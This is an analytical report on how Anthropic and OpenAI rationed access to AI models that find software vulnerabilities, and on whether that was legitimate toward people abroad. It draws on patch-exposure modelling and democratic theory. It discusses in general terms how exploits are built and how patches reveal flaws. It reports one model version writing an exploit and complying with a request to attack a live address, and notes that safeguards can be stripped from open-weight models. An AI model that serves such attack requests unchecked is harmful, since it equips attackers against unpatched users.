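# Legitimacy toward people abroad when access to AI cyber capabilities is allocated

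## Who chose the first users of AI tools that find software flaws

Some AI models are now better than all but the most skilled human specialists at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. In 2026 two US companies, Anthropic (developer of Claude) and OpenAI (developer of ChatGPT), withheld their strongest such models, or those models' security functions, from the general public. They let certain organisations use them first, and the US government took part in some of the later choices. Here, an "access decision" is a decision about which organisations may use a restricted AI model to find flaws.

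The same operating systems, browsers and server programs run in nearly every country, so an access decision made in California can make a hospital in Peru or a bank in Kenya more or less safe, though nobody there had any part in it. Whether anyone had the moral standing to decide for those people is a question for political philosophy, but the answer depends on some facts about software and what the two companies did.

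### Flaws, attacks and fixes

When a messaging app receives a photo, it might read the picture's size from the file, set aside that much memory and copy the picture into it. If the programmer forgot to check that the size given is correct, a file labelled with a small size but containing a large picture will spill over into neighbouring memory and overwrite whatever the app keeps there.

The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An attacker who notices it can craft a photo whose overflow contains commands that the phone will carry out. That photo is an exploit, a working method of using a vulnerability to attack a system. The developer can respond with a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability, in this case perhaps by adding two lines that compare the sizes. The patch protects only the phones whose owners install it. If attackers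 send such photos before a fix exists, the vulnerability is a zero-day, because the developer has had no days to repair it.

Companies use the term "zero-day" loosely. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic applied it to any flaw that the software's developers did not previously know about. The thousands of zero-days it claimed to have found are therefore previously unknown flaws, and the total does not show how many of them criminals had already used.

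Attackers and defenders do much the same work. Both search code for missing checks and try to trigger the flaw. Defenders often need a working exploit too, because running it against a repaired copy is a good way to test the repair. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how little a request reveals about the user's purpose. The user asked for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused, while the version for vetted defenders wrote the exploit and instructions for removing the flaw. When the user then asked for an attack on a live address, the defenders' version also refused, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive of the three, complied.

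A hospital's own tester and a criminal could type identical requests. They differ in whether they have permission to test the target, which the model cannot determine from the text. Filtering requests by content will therefore either let some attackers through or turn away some defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI responded by vetting users, which requires a company to choose among them.

### Project Glasswing

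On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its choice of first users for Claude Mythos Preview. The company had not trained this general-purpose model specifically for security work; its skill there came from its skill at programming. Anthropic reported that the model had found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for unusually tight security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. The maintainers of all three had issued patches by the time of the announcement.

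Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven have their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

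There is an obvious case for a list like this, because when Apple or Microsoft finds and patches a flaw, customers abroad can install the patch too, and few other companies could reach as many machines. JPMorganChase fits this reasoning less well, since a bank mainly uses software rather than supplying it. Anthropic gave no partner-by-partner reasons, so an outside reader can only guess why this bank was on the list and no European or Asian bank was among the named partners.

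The launch text is also inconsistent about whose security was at stake. In places Anthropic wrote of the software that "all of us" depend on. Elsewhere it presented the work as a security priority for democratic states and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. The only government it mentioned talking to about the model was the US government. It did suggest that an independent body with members from the private and public sectors might be a better home for such projects in the medium term.

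Some organisations abroad soon gained access. On 16 April, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that Anthropic planned to give the model to British financial institutions within days. The large expansion came on 2 June, when *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. If the number of countries was close to 15, the expansion reached roughly one state in twelve, though Anthropic said that most of the new members provide critical infrastructure to many more countries than those where they are based.

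Anthropic chose the new members after several weeks of what it described as close collaboration with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Its published criteria were broad. A successful attack on an organisation's code had to be potentially catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most members such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start. For later rounds, the company promised to prioritise essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. It did not name the new members or their countries, or explain how it ranked qualified candidates. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and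 ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

A week later Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for a place. It also noted that selective access lets a company sell dangerous functions to approved customers while keeping them from attackers, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering a stock-market listing. The companies choosing the users therefore had their own interests in the outcome. This doesn't show that money drove the selection, and Anthropic was itself paying for much of the early usage.

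On the day of that report, Anthropic released two versions of its next model. The public got Claude Fable 5, which blocks high-risk security requests and passes them to a weaker model, while Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions. Soon afterward, in June, the US government issued a directive to suspend access to both.

By late summer Anthropic was also offering limited access to Mythos 5. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), dated 21 August, the company argued that most of the danger comes from direct control of the model, because it lets a user steer the model towards an attack. Customers on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they could not ask for an exploit. Direct access through Glasswing continued to grow "in collaboration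 with our partners in the U.S. Government", with a focus on those who protect critical infrastructure.

### OpenAI's restricted programmes

OpenAI started with a wider group of users. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme let security workers apply for a less restricted GPT-5.5 after an identity check, and on 7 May it added GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained this first preview mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so in May it was chiefly rationing permission to use capabilities that GPT-5.5 already had. OpenAI said that conversations with security leaders in "federal and state government" and in major companies had informed its approach, and the wording suggests that the officials were American.

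In August the company replaced this arrangement with two tiers called Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) recommended the first, Daybreak Blue, to most defenders. The second, Daybreak Red, gave access to specialised models, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, for attack testing and research into new flaws. On a test of requests for things like exploit chains and ways around a login, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model on which it was built, completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Blue access. OpenAI designed the test and reported the results itself, and the figures measure how readily the models comply more than how skilled they are, but they give an idea of how much depends on an applicant's tier.

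The restriction on GPT-6 Astra also concerned capability. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for matching safeguards to risks. With suitable tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to open its advanced security functions first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue users. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the testers included the US government and companies already in the trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

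The same pattern held in November for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI described as better than Astra at most security tasks. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relayed reports that a limited number of Red customers would get it first, while thousands of security professionals took part in Daybreak as a whole. Some researchers objected that the limits on Blue left them worse off than attackers, who can download an open-weight model (one whose files are public) and remove its safeguards.

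### The rules at the start of December 2026

By then both companies had turned their initial hand-picked lists into application procedures. On 6 October, Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, all of which include its Mythos models, and moved Glasswing members into the highest. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as of 2 December and OpenAI's Daybreak help page as of 30 November.

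| Tier | Who may apply | What approval opens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities | Anthropic, usually within two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attack tests, exploit development | Anthropic, with a target of two weeks |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government; no target date |
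| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, businesses, governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and earlier general models | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra; GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber after a separate approval | OpenAI |

This is much more open than the arrangement in April. An independent researcher with a paid account and a passport can now apply for a Mythos model, and a testing firm can read in advance what evidence Anthropic wants. Firms outside the United States can provide several of the accepted forms of evidence, such as membership of FIRST, an international forum of security teams, or accreditation under the British CHECK scheme. Anthropic has also made explicit that it may withdraw access at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days.

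Access to the top tiers remains narrow. An operator outside the United States that wants Mythos to attack its own interbank system, to find the weak points before criminals do, has to pass a review that involves the US government. Anthropic's rules don't specify whether US officials can veto an application or what standard they use to judge one. OpenAI's promised step from Red to Blue had not taken full effect for Astra. Users whose organisations held only Blue approval still met the standard safeguards on Astra, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red approval.

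OpenAI says that it weighs an applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use, and the applicant's ability "to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Of all the criteria in either company's rules, this last one comes closest to covering the interests of people who are not applying. But OpenAI judges those interests itself, and neither company's procedure gives those people a way to present their own views.

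### Correct, accepted, legitimate

None of this shows that the companies chose badly. A panel with perfect information might have drawn up the same list as Anthropic did in April. Facts about attacks and repairs can do much to settle whether the decision was correct. The researchers who complain about Daybreak Blue are also arguing about correctness, since they think OpenAI has drawn the line in the wrong place.

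Whether people accept a decision is a separate question. The organisations that lobbied Anthropic for access evidently went along with its role in deciding who could use the model. This may prove little, because an organisation with no other way to get the model has every reason to ask, whatever it thinks of the arrangement. Most people who depend on the software have probably never heard of Project Glasswing, so they have neither accepted nor rejected it.

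In this report, legitimacy means the moral standing to make a decision for others. Social scientists often use the word to mean acceptance, which is one reason debates about legitimacy become confused. A surgeon who operates on a conscious adult without asking has no right to make that decision, even if the operation is the right one and the patient is later glad of it. Conversely, an elected government may choose foolishly on a matter that was entirely its own to decide.

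One common source of standing is a mandate, which is authority that a defined group of people has given to a government or other body to decide for them. American voters give one to their government, and shareholders, through a board, give a much narrower one to a company's managers. Neither group can hand over authority that belongs to somebody else. There may be other sources of legitimacy, and it is debatable whether a government's mandate at home can justify what it does to people abroad.

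One objection to the surgeon comparison is that a patient's body belongs to the patient, whereas Anthropic built Mythos, and companies ordinarily choose their customers without asking the rest of the world. On this view, no one needed authority over people abroad to lend a tool to Microsoft. Anyone defending the comparison has to reply that this tool differs from ordinary goods because giving it to some people changes the dangers others face. Much of the dispute depends on how far that is true, which is partly an empirical question.

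Urgency is another possible defence, but it is stronger for the first list than for the later programmes. An emergency excuses a decision-maker from consulting people only while it prevents consultation, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient. There was hardly time in April to consult people around the world, and Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. By December, however, the two companies were running permanent programmes with forms, tiers and target dates.

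Outsiders are people whom an access decision affects but who are neither citizens of the state that makes it nor represented by the company that makes it. No outsider authorised Anthropic to draw up its lists, OpenAI to set its tiers or US officials to join in the reviews. Some outsiders work for or bank with an organisation that received access, which perhaps gave them a share of the protection. But when a British bank receives a model from Anthropic, that does not authorise Anthropic to choose on behalf of the British public, still less on behalf of people in countries where no organisation received access.

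## How one country's access changes security in others

A clinic may use Windows and Chrome even if no organisation in its country received Claude Mythos Preview. When Microsoft and Google use the model to repair those products, they also change the clinic's exposure to attack, and sometimes increase it.

Here, an access decision affects a person if it changes how likely they are to suffer a loss from an attack on software, or how large the loss would be. The change depends on which alternative the decision is compared with. The company could have given the model to nobody, to other organisations or to everyone, and the actual decision may leave a person better off than one of these alternatives would have and worse off than another. The definition covers gains as well as losses, and it includes people who have never heard of the model. It leaves open whether being affected entitles anyone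 to a say in the decision.

Access in one country can affect people in another through five channels:

- **Shared patches.** A company finds and repairs a flaw, and foreign users of the same product can install the repair.
- **Clues for attackers.** A published patch reveals where the flaw was, which endangers whoever installs it late.
- **Excluded products.** Companies that cannot get the model search their code with weaker tools, so their customers keep flaws that the model might have found.
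- **Displaced researchers.** Independent specialists who used to search a partner's code move to code where they don't compete with the model.
- **Spreading attacks.** An attack on one system reaches others that are connected to it or depend on it.

### More flaws found and repaired

Most of the direct evidence comes from one study, Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), which treated Project Glasswing as a natural experiment. The data came mainly from the CVE List, the international register where companies and researchers publish software flaws, each with a date and the affected product. Mosk counted the flaws published from October 2025 to September 2026 for 13 firms with access (Anthropic's eleven launch partners, Anthropic itself and IBM, which joined in May) and for 267 Chinese firms.

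Chinese firms are a useful comparison because Anthropic has barred majority Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join Glasswing. Companies elsewhere may have joined in June without an announcement. Mosk uses difference-in-differences, which compares the growth in published flaws at firms with access to the growth at firms without it. The gap measures the effect of access if published flaws would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate in both groups. Two checks support that assumption. The groups did not diverge significantly before the partners got early access in March, and the method showed no effect when Mosk pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier.

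Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access disclosed about 36 more flaws per firm per month, an increase of about 120% on a previous average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the increase wasn't just trivial flaws. Disclosures of flaws found by the firms' own staff rose from about 4 to 32 per firm per month. The firms took no longer than before to fix flaws reported by outsiders.

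Mosk describes the comparison as one with Chinese and Russian firms, but few Russian companies publish in the CVE List. The nine in the sample added only ten flaws and did not change the estimate. A comparison with 26 large companies from outside China gives a smaller and less certain increase of about 40%. That comparison stops in May, before the June expansion could have given some of the 26 access, so it leaves out the months when the partners' disclosures were highest. The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, but its size depends on the comparison group.

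Caution is also warranted because this is a working paper by a single author, dated November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. Anthropic picked some of the world's largest software producers rather than choosing firms at random, and those producers might have been about to find more flaws anyway. Chinese firms also publish under different rules, which require them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restrict what anyone may share abroad. Mosk looked for signs that China had tightened secrecy after April and found none, but concedes that public data cannot reveal flaws the authorities kept out of every register.

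For the clinic, the most important gap is that Mosk has no data on whether users installed the patches, so the study cannot show that any particular machine became safer. It does show that companies issued more patches and that Linux distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users, passed them on as quickly as before, typically within a day.

Mosk cites a statement by Anthropic in May that its partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. The study's own estimate implies roughly 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. Finding a flaw doesn't protect users in any country until the partner repairs it, and the pace of repair, more than the pace of discovery, may now limit the benefit.

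### What attackers learn from a patch

Attackers can compare the repaired version of a program with the old one, and the changes are a good guide to where the flaw was. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) cites evidence that the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Someone who installs the patch the same evening may be fine, but someone who takes three months is left until then with a flaw that attackers might never have noticed if nobody had repaired it.

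Mosk finds that attackers exploited a smaller share of the partners' flaws after the launch, but this was because the partners published more flaws, mostly ones that attackers were not using. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. Relative to Chinese firms, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds. Both before and after the launch, the partners published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, and this number did not change significantly relative to the large companies outside China. Mosk calls the decline in the share "suggestive", because with only 13 firms in the group that had access, the estimate may look more precise than it is. The counts are also imprecise, and rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall.

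For people with unpatched machines, the number of exploited flaws matters more than the share of flaws that are exploited, since a longer list of flaws that nobody attacks does not make them safer. But Mosk's data record only whether attackers used a flaw at all, not how many victims they attacked or where. A flaw used against three companies counts the same as one used against 300,000 machines. The total could therefore have stayed stable while attacks fell in countries that patch quickly and rose in countries that patch slowly. The measurements also end three months after publication, when people who install patches slowly may still be exposed.

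Other figures in the study suggest a growing burden on those users. The number of partners' flaws with published exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the large companies outside China, roughly matching the rise in disclosures. Researchers write much of this code to demonstrate a flaw, but attackers can copy it. Microsoft's disclosed flaws rose from about 100 a month before the launch to about 590 a month between June and September, and Google's rose from 70 to about 670. Companies bundle many repairs into one update, so the clinic doesn't have to install six times as many Microsoft updates, but each one it skips leaves more flaws unrepaired.

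Slow patching is common even in rich countries. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* reports on a 2026 assessment by the EU agency ENISA. Among the IT service management providers surveyed, 45% took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, and 43% had gone a full year without a cybersecurity assessment. These companies run systems for other organisations, so each delay exposes their customers too. ENISA has also found that public administrations often take more than three months to install patches, according to the news site it-daily.

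The same assessment gives EU countries an average score of 71.53 out of 100 for cybersecurity. That index tracks national policies and practices, and companies can patch slowly even where the government has good policies. ENISA's figures make it unsafe to assume that a patch reaches most important machines within a few weeks, but they cover only the EU, so they do not show how fast organisations patch in Peru or Kenya.

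### An invented example with two countries

A simple calculation shows how the same patch can help one country and harm another. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a flaw affects 4 million machines in country A and 6 million in country B. A company with early access to a restricted model finds the flaw and publishes a patch, and an exploit appears the same day. The share of unpatched machines halves every week in A and every four weeks in B. Each week that one machine stays unpatched counts as one machine-week of exposure.

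If a country has N machines and its unpatched share halves every h weeks, then N × 2^(−t/h) machines remain unpatched after t weeks. The total over all later weeks is N × h / ln 2, or about 1.44 × N × h, machine-weeks. That is 5.8 million for A and 34.6 million for B. B accounts for 86% of the combined total, although it has only 60% of the machines.

Now suppose nobody had found the flaw early. With probability q, attackers discover it and use it for ten weeks before anyone notices. The company then publishes a patch, which users install at the same speed as before. With probability 1 − q, attackers never find the flaw and nobody is harmed. Expected exposure without early discovery is therefore q × (10N + 1.44 × N × h). Early patching helps a country only if its exposure after the early patch is lower than this.

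| | Country A | Country B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 4 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| Exposure after an early patch (million machine-weeks) | 5.8 | 34.6 | 40.4 |
| Exposure if attackers find the flaw first | 45.8 | 94.6 | 140.4 |
| Expected exposure without early discovery, at q = 25% | 11.4 | 23.7 | 35.1 |
| Early patching helps if q exceeds | 13% | 37% | 29% |

At q = 25%, early patching halves A's expected exposure and raises B's by almost half. The difference comes only from how quickly each country installs patches. The thresholds don't depend on the number of machines, so B would be in the same position if it were a tenth of the size.

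B's assumed patching speed is plausible. About 10% of its machines would still lack the patch after thirteen weeks, while 45% of the providers ENISA surveyed needed more than three months to patch. The comparison is rough, because ENISA's figure is a share of companies and B's is a share of machines, but it suggests that parts of the EU are more like B than A.

Other assumptions in the example are harsher than reality. Of the 9,246 flaws that Mosk counted in the partners' products between January 2024 and March 2026, attackers had used only 2.4% by late October 2026. If an exploit follows the patch only one time in ten, both thresholds fall to a tenth of their value, and B gains as soon as q exceeds about 4%. B's threshold also drops, to about 18%, if attackers need four weeks to build an exploit from the patch while those who found the flaw themselves already have one. It drops to about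 22% if B halves its unpatched share every two weeks instead of every four. In either case, early patching helps both countries at q = 25%.

One simplification has the opposite effect. The example treats a week of secret attacks by whoever found the flaw and a week in which every criminal can read the patch as equally dangerous. Mosk cites earlier research in which attacks on a flaw rose by several orders of magnitude after it became public. If each machine-week after publication is five times as dangerous as one before it, the thresholds rise to 42% for A and 74% for B.

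Nobody has measured q for the flaws that Mythos found. It is probably rising, since attackers will get better models too. Mosk cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading Chinese models perform about as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier, and anyone can download such models. At q = 50%, early patching would help both A and B in the basic example. The case for searching early on behalf of slow patchers is much stronger if attackers are about to find the same flaws anyway.

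### Companies and researchers outside the programme

Chinese firms kept examining their products after Anthropic shut them out. In the six months after the launch, the number of flaws published in Chinese products rose from about 157 to 193 a month. But these products were not searched with the strongest tool. On ExploitBench, a test in which models try to build working exploits, Mythos Preview scores 57.2, while GLM-5.2, one of the most capable Chinese models, scores 21.4. Chinese firms could use domestic models such as GLM-5.2 but had no lawful access to Mythos.

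This matters outside China because firms such as Huawei, Lenovo and TP-Link sell their products around the world. Anthropic's ownership rule can therefore affect the security of a household in Brazil with a TP-Link router. The exploited flaws in Mosk's Chinese group were mostly in routers and cameras, which attackers assemble into large networks of infected devices. The first evidence of an attack appeared a median of 175 days after a flaw was published, compared with the day of publication for flaws in the partners' products. If leaving these products out of the search has led to more attacks, a study that ends in October 2026 would probably have missed many of them.

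Independent researchers may have made up a little of the difference. Large companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports of valid flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 external researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Reports on Chinese code rose too, though that estimate rests on few people. The researchers were as likely to be active as before, so they seem to have switched to other companies' code rather than quit.

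Customers of companies without access could gain from this, including customers in countries that got nothing from Glasswing directly, but the amounts are small. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on the partners' code, the fall comes to about one flaw per person every two years. That is roughly 40 a month in total, compared with about 470 extra disclosures a month at the partners. Part of the fall may also continue a drift that began in 2025. Overall, external reports on the partners' products roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had no credited reports in 2024.

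Researchers who live on bounties also have reason to look for vulnerabilities where someone will pay for them. If a maker of cheap cameras offers no reward, it may attract little of the displaced effort, even if many people abroad rely on its cameras.

### Attacks that spread

The 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya attacks show how widely the effects of one software flaw can spread. WannaCry used an exploit for Windows that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a patch about two months earlier, but many computer owners had not installed it, so WannaCry still locked computers in around 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. NotPetya started a month later with a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software and reached the shipping company Maersk, among others. It used stolen passwords as well as the Windows flaw, so it could take over patched machines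 inside a company's network.

People can therefore be affected even if they do not own the vulnerable product, or if they patched it on the first day. For example, a patient suffers when a hospital shuts down because someone else was late to patch. B's 34.6 million machine-weeks also put country A in the example at risk, since an attacker can use machines in B to reach A.

In May 2026, Computer Weekly's *AI cyber attack threatens global financial crisis, warns International Monetary Fund* reported on a blog post in which senior IMF officials applied this worry to banking. Banks share cloud services, and they share some of their digital foundations with energy, telecommunications and government, so a single flaw could affect many institutions at once. The officials also warned that emerging economies are disproportionately exposed. This suggests that the countries least likely to have received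 access may also suffer most from a delay in patching, though the article gives no estimate of how much more exposed they are, and the warning does not measure Glasswing's effect on them.

Officials in a country that did expect access had a similar concern. Kutler and Weldon (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos* that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, argued that the spillovers are too large for a purely national approach because the institutions are so heavily connected. A bank with access to Mythos can examine its own code, but it still sends payments through banks without access.

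### Models with one kind of defender

Two theoretical papers from 2026 compare ways a company could release a model like Mythos, including giving it to defenders first. Both find conditions in which a head start for defenders is best.

Landolt and colleagues describe a game between an AI company, a defender and an attacker. The company moves first and decides how long to keep a new model from attackers. The defender then has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, publish it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit. The attacker can also wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Because the defender has more steps, giving both sides a better model leaves the defender no better off on balance and increases attacks. Giving it only to the defender gives the defender an advantage. In the game's version of the Mythos release, the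 best head start lasts about 168 days and reduces attack frequency by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. Across four successive model releases, a head start was the best option in 80% to 95% of simulated cases.

Those percentages describe how robust the result is to changes in the inputs, which are uncertain. Nobody had measured how often each AI model completes each step, so the researchers asked five simulated experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, to estimate the rates from published test results. They also warn that their figure for how long the head start lasts in calendar time is approximate.

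For people abroad, the main limitation is that the game has one defender and one speed of installation. In the game, installation is complete nine weeks after the patch, based on an average repair time of 63 days in the software sector. Many organisations take longer than that, as ENISA's survey confirms. The game includes the danger of late patching, and the attacker relies on published patches most when installation is slow, but the danger applies to all users at an average rate. Landolt and colleagues leave differences among defenders to future work.

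Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who can't get an equivalent elsewhere. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal a comparable model or use a foreign one, while a small hospital can do neither. If attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, restriction gives the attackers an advantage. But public release also equips casual attackers who would never have found a substitute, so this advantage alone doesn't settle whether to release the model.

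In Commey's model, a head start creates protection only if the selected defenders finish deploying it before attackers find a substitute and before the AI model becomes public. If deployment takes two years on average, attackers need three months on average, and the head start lasts one year, the chance of success is about 11%. With Commey's baseline values, a head start narrowly beats public release with safeguards. But when Commey varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations, public release with safeguards was best in 43.6% and a head start in 31.3%. These shares depend heavily on the illustrative ranges chosen for the inputs, and Commey says they are not probabilities.

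Commey's model comes closer to representing the position of people abroad because it separates selected defenders from everyone else. But it still treats the excluded defenders as a single group with one average speed, and it uses one deployment rate for protection. Under Commey's formula, with the baseline head start of 1.72 years and the baseline speed at which attackers find substitutes, the chance of success is 72% if deployment takes about five months on average, as in the baseline, and 32% if it takes two years. Two countries with the same head start could therefore have very different chances of success, but a model with one rate would give only a blend of the two.

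Adding A's and B's exposure together hides the difference between them in the invented example. Early patching reduces their total exposure whenever q exceeds 29%, but B's own exposure falls only when q exceeds 37%. If q is 33%, an analyst who looks at the total would approve of early patching, because A's gain of about 9 million machine-weeks outweighs B's loss of about 3 million.

Both papers compare ways of releasing a model that already exists, whereas the example compares an early search with no search, so it isn't evidence that either paper recommends the wrong policy. Suppose that public release would have let attackers find the flaw before the company did in 60% of cases. B's expected exposure would then be about 71 million machine-weeks, compared with 34.6 million when only the company has the model and 23.7 million when nobody has it and q is 25%. The company's head start therefore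 leaves B worse off than if nobody had used the model, but better off than under public release. Public release might also have given B's defenders a tool for testing and installing patches faster. The example leaves out this benefit, which could matter a great deal, judging by Commey's argument.

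## The principle that everyone affected should have a say

If Anthropic had wanted to hold a vote in April 2026 on which organisations should get Claude Mythos Preview, it would first have had to decide who could vote. It could have asked its shareholders, American citizens or everyone who uses Windows, and each group might have chosen different defenders. An earlier vote on who should vote would not have helped, because somebody would have had to choose those voters too.

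Political theorists call the group of people entitled to take part in a decision the demos. The problem of deciding who belongs to it is known as the boundary problem, a name from a 1983 essay by Frederick Whelan. Voting is one way a demos settles its affairs, so the demos has to exist before anyone can vote. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) quotes Whelan's conclusion that the problem is "insoluble within the framework of democratic theory".

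One response is to accept whatever demos already exists. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that each people may define itself as it likes, and that a society can exclude women or a racial group from voting and still be a democracy. The political scientist Robert Dahl replied that Britain would then have been a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. Song agrees with Dahl and thinks that Whelan gave up too early. A procedure alone cannot determine who should take part in it, but people's reasons for valuing democratic procedure may also show whom it should include.

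Dahl argued in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions "should have the right to participate in that government". He doubted that anyone would find a better general rule, and he was reluctant to dismiss the implication that Latin Americans should have a vote in US elections. Later writers extended the rule to companies and other organisations. In this broader form, the all-affected-interests principle is the claim that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

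### From equal standing to a say

The argument for the principle can be set out in five steps:

1. Everyone's interests matter equally, wherever they live.
2. Some decisions make a difference to the interests of people who have no part in them.
3. Deciders who don't answer to those people tend to neglect or misjudge their interests.
4. A say in the decision is the right protection against such neglect.
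5. Therefore, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, adds that people should have a say because influence over the decisions that shape their lives is part of their autonomy. Without it, they would lack some autonomy even if the deciders considered their interests and chose well.

Few people deny that the interests of a Peruvian matter as much, morally, as those of a Californian, although many think a government may put its own citizens first. Decisions about access clearly affect people abroad. There is also some evidence that well-meaning organisations become less accountable to the people they affect. Fung describes a 2011 study in which Schmitz, Raggo and Bruno-van Vijfeljken asked leaders of international charities whom they should answer to and whom they actually answered to. The leaders said they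 should answer to the people they served, among others, but in practice answered mainly to donors and board members. If charities that exist to help people abroad have this problem, a company with investors probably has it too.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, points out that a say may achieve nothing, since a majority can outvote the newcomers or harden its position in response to them. A say is also sometimes the wrong protection. A job applicant has a great deal at stake in an appointment but should not sit on the selection committee, and employees of firms bidding for a government contract should not help to award it. Miller thinks people can normally demand only that the deciders give their interests due consideration. This sometimes requires consulting them and, less often, giving them a place in the deciding body.

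The comparison with job applicants fits the software companies that applied for Mythos, which should not vote on their own applications. A clinic that merely runs their software is more like a patient at a hospital that is appointing a surgeon. The patient has no vote either, but can expect the committee to be impartial. A hospital committee usually works under employment law and answers to a board that can dismiss it. But nobody outside Anthropic can check whether its selectors gave a Peruvian clinic's interests any weight, or do anything about it if they didn't. Miller's argument shows that due consideration could replace a say, but only where something ensures that those interests are considered.

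### Actually, probably or possibly affected

Suppose an access programme has one place left. The candidates are a company that makes hospital software for Peru and Chile and another that makes payment software for Kenya and Uganda. For simplicity, assume that the winner's users become safer and nobody else's security changes.

If only Peruvians and Chileans vote, they choose the hospital software, and the decision affects exactly the people who voted. If only Kenyans and Ugandans vote, they choose the payment software, and the same is true. Both electorates satisfy the rule that those actually affected should decide, so the rule gives no way to choose between them before the vote.

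The political theorist Robert Goodin built a general argument on this difficulty in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), which both Fung and Song quote. Who is affected by a decision depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. Goodin therefore called the "actually affected" version of the principle incoherent, because no one can know who may vote until the vote is over.

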